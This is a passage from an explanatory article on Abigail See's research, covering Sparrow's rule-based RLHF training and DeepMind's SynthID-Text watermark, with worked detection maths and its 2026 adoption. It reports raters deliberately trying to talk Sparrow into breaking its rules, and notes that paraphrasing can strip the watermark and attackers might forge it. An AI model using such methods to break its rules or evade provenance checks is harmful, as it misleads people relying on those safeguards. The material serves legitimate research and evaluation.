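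See's thesis, finished in August 2021, combines these studies with the pointer-generator network. She traced four problems across this work: choosing a decoding method, avoiding repetition, preventing hallucination and other unwanted output, and evaluating the results. The tests also became more realistic, moving from overlap scores for news summaries to paid raters and then to Alexa users with their own reasons for talking. See noted that, apart from translation, these systems weren't yet in wide use, and asked what they would need before people could use them in real life.

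In the Snorkel AI interview, published that November, she called her control work at Facebook "quite rudimentary" because the attributes were so basic, and doubted that such methods were the best way to fix bland or repetitive text. She thought scale had since fixed some of the blandness, a more optimistic view than in the story paper, where she and her co-authors had expected data alone to do little about repetition.

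She thought control was as important as ever, because a model that writes longer and more convincing text can go wrong in more ways, including by producing fake news. Her most concrete goal was factual grounding, meaning that the source document should support everything a model writes in a summary or an answer. She thought hallucination was probably the main obstacle to using neural models for such work.

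That view of the obstacle is now out of date. Browsers summarize news fairly accurately, though Xia and colleagues still found some unsupported details. Her point about blandness has held up better, since *Beyond Fluent Responses* starts from the premise that the quality of chatbot replies has "substantially improved".

The Alexa team had blocked anything controversial because the chatbot couldn't discuss it properly, and See acknowledged that this disappointed people who wanted to talk about issues that mattered to them. She hoped that later chatbots could discuss divisive subjects accurately without excluding anyone, which she called "a really tall order".

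Asked about misconceptions, See said that the public tends to equate AI with artificial general intelligence, or even with a sentient being, whereas most practical AI is narrow and does one particular job. Most of the systems she had built were narrow in this way, but today's large language models are less so, since they can now summarize without being specially adapted for it.

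## Work at DeepMind on Sparrow and the SynthID text watermark

In September 2022, DeepMind published Sparrow, a dialogue agent that answers questions and can quote evidence from Google Search. It was DeepMind's attempt at the factual grounding that See had called for. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how it works.

See is one of the Sparrow paper's 34 authors. The contributions statement lists her only under "exploratory experiments", as one of 11 people, and does not describe the experiments. It credits others with the architecture, the training and the rules. Sumanth Dathathri and Po-Sen Huang, who are also listed under "exploratory experiments", later worked with her on SynthID-Text.

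### Sparrow's rules and evidence

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, plus a prompt that showed it how a good conversation goes. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

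Raters picked the best of several replies from Sparrow. In a separate task, they received one of Sparrow's 23 rules, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. The rules covered matters such as threats, stereotypes, financial advice and claiming to have feelings. DeepMind trained one scoring model to predict which replies people preferred and another to predict broken rules, and used both scores to train Sparrow.

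Earlier projects had mostly asked raters about harm in general. To compare that approach with asking about specific rules, the team collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to provoke the model into either breaking one specific rule or making any kind of harmful statement. Other raters then judged whether Sparrow's untrained predecessor had broken any specific harm rule. Their agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When they applied a single general rule against harmful statements to the same conversations, agreement was 0.37.

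People also found more breaches of a specific rule when they targeted it, especially if they might not otherwise have thought of it, as with the rule on financial advice. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a scoring model that considered one rule at a time ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that learned only a general idea of safety from the same data. The general rule was still useful for finding gaps, and at least 19 conversations exposed harms that no specific rule covered.

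The best version of Sparrow wrote eight candidates for each answer, four of them based on search results, and showed the user the one with the highest combined score. See and Manning had similarly ranked a chatbot's possible replies by predicted dissatisfaction.

People who set out to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the original prompted model when it could choose whether to search. A supported answer can still be false if the source is wrong, and the team didn't study how trustworthy the sources were. In a separate check of 100 ordinary conversations, some of the authors judged around 80% of Sparrow's answers to be true or mostly true.

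The 8% figure is an average, and training brought no improvement on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that web pages often supported bad answers on these subjects. They had also collected less training data on upsetting topics, to protect the raters.

Sparrow's stereotype bias rose after reinforcement learning. Its score went from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, a test of how models interpret pronouns, where 0 means no overall lean and 1 means the model always favors the stereotype. On a set of questions with too little information to answer, its average bias score doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, largely because the model had become less likely to say that it didn't know. Raters who check one conversation at a time can easily miss this kind of bias. For example, a chatbot might never insult women in science but seldom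 mention any when people ask about notable scientists.

See co-authored a DeepMind study in which radiologists compared chest X-ray reports written by an AI system with reports written by clinicians.

### How SynthID-Text works

See had a more prominent place in the work on SynthID-Text, a generative watermark. Such a watermark is a statistical signal that a program puts into text by how it chooses tokens, and the holder of a secret key can detect it. Google DeepMind announced the technology in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) in May, and the full method appeared in *Nature* that October. See is listed second of the *Nature* paper's 24 authors, after Dathathri, which suggests a large contribution but doesn't show which parts of the work were hers. The last author is Pushmeet Kohli, with whom she had written her 2014 paper on the power of political parties.

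*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for identifying AI-written text, designed for use on every answer a company's chatbot gives. Keeping a copy of every answer would raise privacy problems. Detectors that look for a machine-like style are unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. A generative watermark avoids both problems by changing only the decoding step, a main subject of See's doctoral work.

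Before choosing each token, the program combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a number called the seed. Anyone with the key can compute the same seed from the same four tokens, but it looks random to everyone else. The program uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.

The program then draws candidates according to the model's usual probabilities, so the same token can appear more than once. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates in four pairs. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first-round score advances, and the program settles ties at random. The second round uses the second set of scores, and so on until one candidate remains and becomes the next token.

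A single round shows why this leaves a trace without changing the model's preferences overall. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4, and the program draws two candidates. The four possible combinations of scores are equally likely:

| Score of A | Score of B | Chance that B wins | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
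| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.62 |

In the first row, B wins unless both candidates are A, so its chance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. In the second row, B wins only if both candidates are B, so its chance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Across all four rows, B's chance averages 0.4, the same as its original probability. But the winner's score averages 0.62, compared with 0.5 for a token chosen without the watermark.

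The extra 0.12 comes entirely from draws in which the two candidates differ. Two copies of the same token have the same score, so the tournament can't raise it. When the tokens differ, there is a 75% chance that at least one scores 1, compared with 50% for a single token. The candidates differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the average gain is 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.12. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the candidates differ only about 2% of the time and the winner's average score is about 0.505, which makes predictable text very hard to watermark.

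See and her co-authors generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that length would need more than a billion candidates for every token, but a program can calculate the outcome without drawing them. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round:

new probability of w = p(w) × (1 + g(w) − r)

Here p(w) is the token's probability before the round, g(w) is its score, and r is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. In the first row of the table, r is 0.4, so B's new probability is 0.4 × (1 + 1 − 0.4) = 0.64. The program repeats the calculation for each round and then draws one token from the final probabilities.

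B's chance stays at 0.4 only on average over many seeds, because each seed favors some words over others. If the same four tokens recurred, the same words would have the same advantage, which can make a model repeat itself in a loop. Nearly all of See's earlier systems had problems with repetition. To avoid adding to it, SynthID-Text switches the watermark off whenever a four-token sequence has already produced a seed in the same response. A stronger version uses more than two candidates in each match, but it changes the model's probabilities and lowers quality somewhat.

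### Detection

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recompute each seed and finds the scores of the token that came next. The simplest method averages these scores over all tokens and rounds, which should give about 0.5 for ordinary text and a higher number for watermarked text. The detector doesn't need access to the language model.

The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts. If a one-round watermark is used and every choice is like the one between A and B, 62% of the scores are 1. Unwatermarked text would produce at least 62 ones in 100 tokens about 1% of the time, but at least 248 in 400 tokens only about once in a million. If every choice were instead between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a watermarked text would need nearly 59,000 tokens to stand out as clearly as the first one does after 100.

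Each extra round adds evidence but uses up some of the model's uncertainty, so later rounds add less. One of the alternative scores therefore gives more weight to the early rounds. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports that this weighting improves detection. Progress in language models can weaken the watermark, because larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and RLHF, the method that trained Sparrow, can make them more certain still.

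### Tests of quality, speed and accuracy

Google tested the watermark on users of its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared the ratings of about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both in the watermark's favor, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller controlled study, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions, and their ratings showed no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

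This is good evidence that people don't notice the watermark in a single answer, but weaker evidence about its effect on variety. Dathathri, See and their co-authors acknowledge that the watermark makes different answers to the same prompt more alike, which someone rating only one answer couldn't see.

The watermark added little delay. On Gemma 7B, a small Google model, it raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. The percentage should be lower on a larger model, since the tournament takes the same time while the rest of the computation takes longer. The paper also shows how to combine watermarking with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up chatbots in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them.

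The main rival was Gumbel sampling, which Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed in 2022. It uses the key and the recent tokens to give each possible next token a random number R between 0 and 1, then chooses the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Like the tournament, it preserves the model's probabilities on average. But for a given key and context, it always chooses the same token.

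Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text easier to detect than Gumbel sampling in texts of the same length. The advantage was larger when the model's word choices were more predictable. SynthID-Text also preserved more variety at the same level of detectability.

Researchers at Meta have since reached a different conclusion. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) cite a large 2025 comparison in which Gumbel sampling offered the best balance of detection and quality "by far". Their own watermark, TextSeal, restores variety to Gumbel sampling by switching at random between two keys, and it beat SynthID-Text in their tests. However, they ran SynthID-Text with 2 to 20 rounds instead of the *Nature* paper's usual 30, and they didn't use its strongest detector. TextSeal's detector can also use a small language model to find the tokens that carry the most evidence. These differences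 may explain part of TextSeal's advantage, so it remains unclear which sampling method is better.

### False accusations and other limits

The strongest detector learns from examples of marked and unmarked text to estimate the probability that a new text carries the watermark. Sander and colleagues at Meta left it out because, they argue, nobody can set a threshold for such a detector that guarantees, say, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. Their own version also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, although they couldn't reproduce the original results.

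The objection is sound, but it applies only to that detector. The *Nature* paper also describes scores that yield a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high by chance. This is the same kind of calculation as the one for 62 ones in 100 tokens. It shouldn't count a repeated phrase as new evidence, because the phrase produces the same scores each time. Meta's researchers removed such repeats before running their test.

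The trained detector catches more watermarked text than a p-value test, but it gives a weaker guarantee against false positives. Most of the paper's results use the trained detector, usually with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human-written answers. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would accuse about 100 students. The paper describes a way to reduce errors by letting the detector decline to judge uncertain cases, but a p-value with a much stricter threshold seems better for accusations with serious consequences.

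Editing the text weakens the watermark. Replacing a word with another that has the same number of tokens changes that word's scores and the seeds for the next four tokens, so light editing leaves much of the evidence in place. A thorough paraphrase by another language model can destroy far more of it. Attackers may also be able to learn enough about a watermark to remove it or forge it on text the model did not generate.

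The method also depends on developers taking part. A detector with Google's key can find text from Google's watermarked models, but not from companies that don't use the watermark. Models that anyone can download are even harder to cover, because users can leave the watermark out. Dathathri, See and their co-authors therefore recommend watermarking as one tool among several.

### Adoption since 2024

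Google had put the watermark into Gemini by the time the paper appeared, and Dathathri and colleagues believed this was the first large-scale use of a generative text watermark. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) has since applied the tournament to DNA sequences produced by AI models.

The most important adoption outside Google came in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from its Claude models. A help article revealed the plan on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) identified the method as a version of SynthID-Text and said the company was using it to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic started with new models and has since added the watermark to older ones,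 including Claude Opus 3, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

Claude's watermark has the limits that the 2024 paper would predict. It is sparse in code and factual passages, and an essay that Claude only proofread may contain too few of its words to show the mark. Even a clear result can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Anthropic uses its own key, so Google's key would not reveal the watermark. In August, Anthropic promised a detection service for developers. Checking without the key is difficult. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) audited Claude from the outside and could not confirm that it had a watermark.

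Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. SynthID is a family of watermarks, and the public site checks only images, video and audio. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists 20 file formats, none of them for text. A teacher therefore can't use the public site to check whether Gemini wrote an essay. The version that Google introduced to testers in May 2025 did accept text, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google unveils SynthID Detector to verify AI-generated content* (2025).
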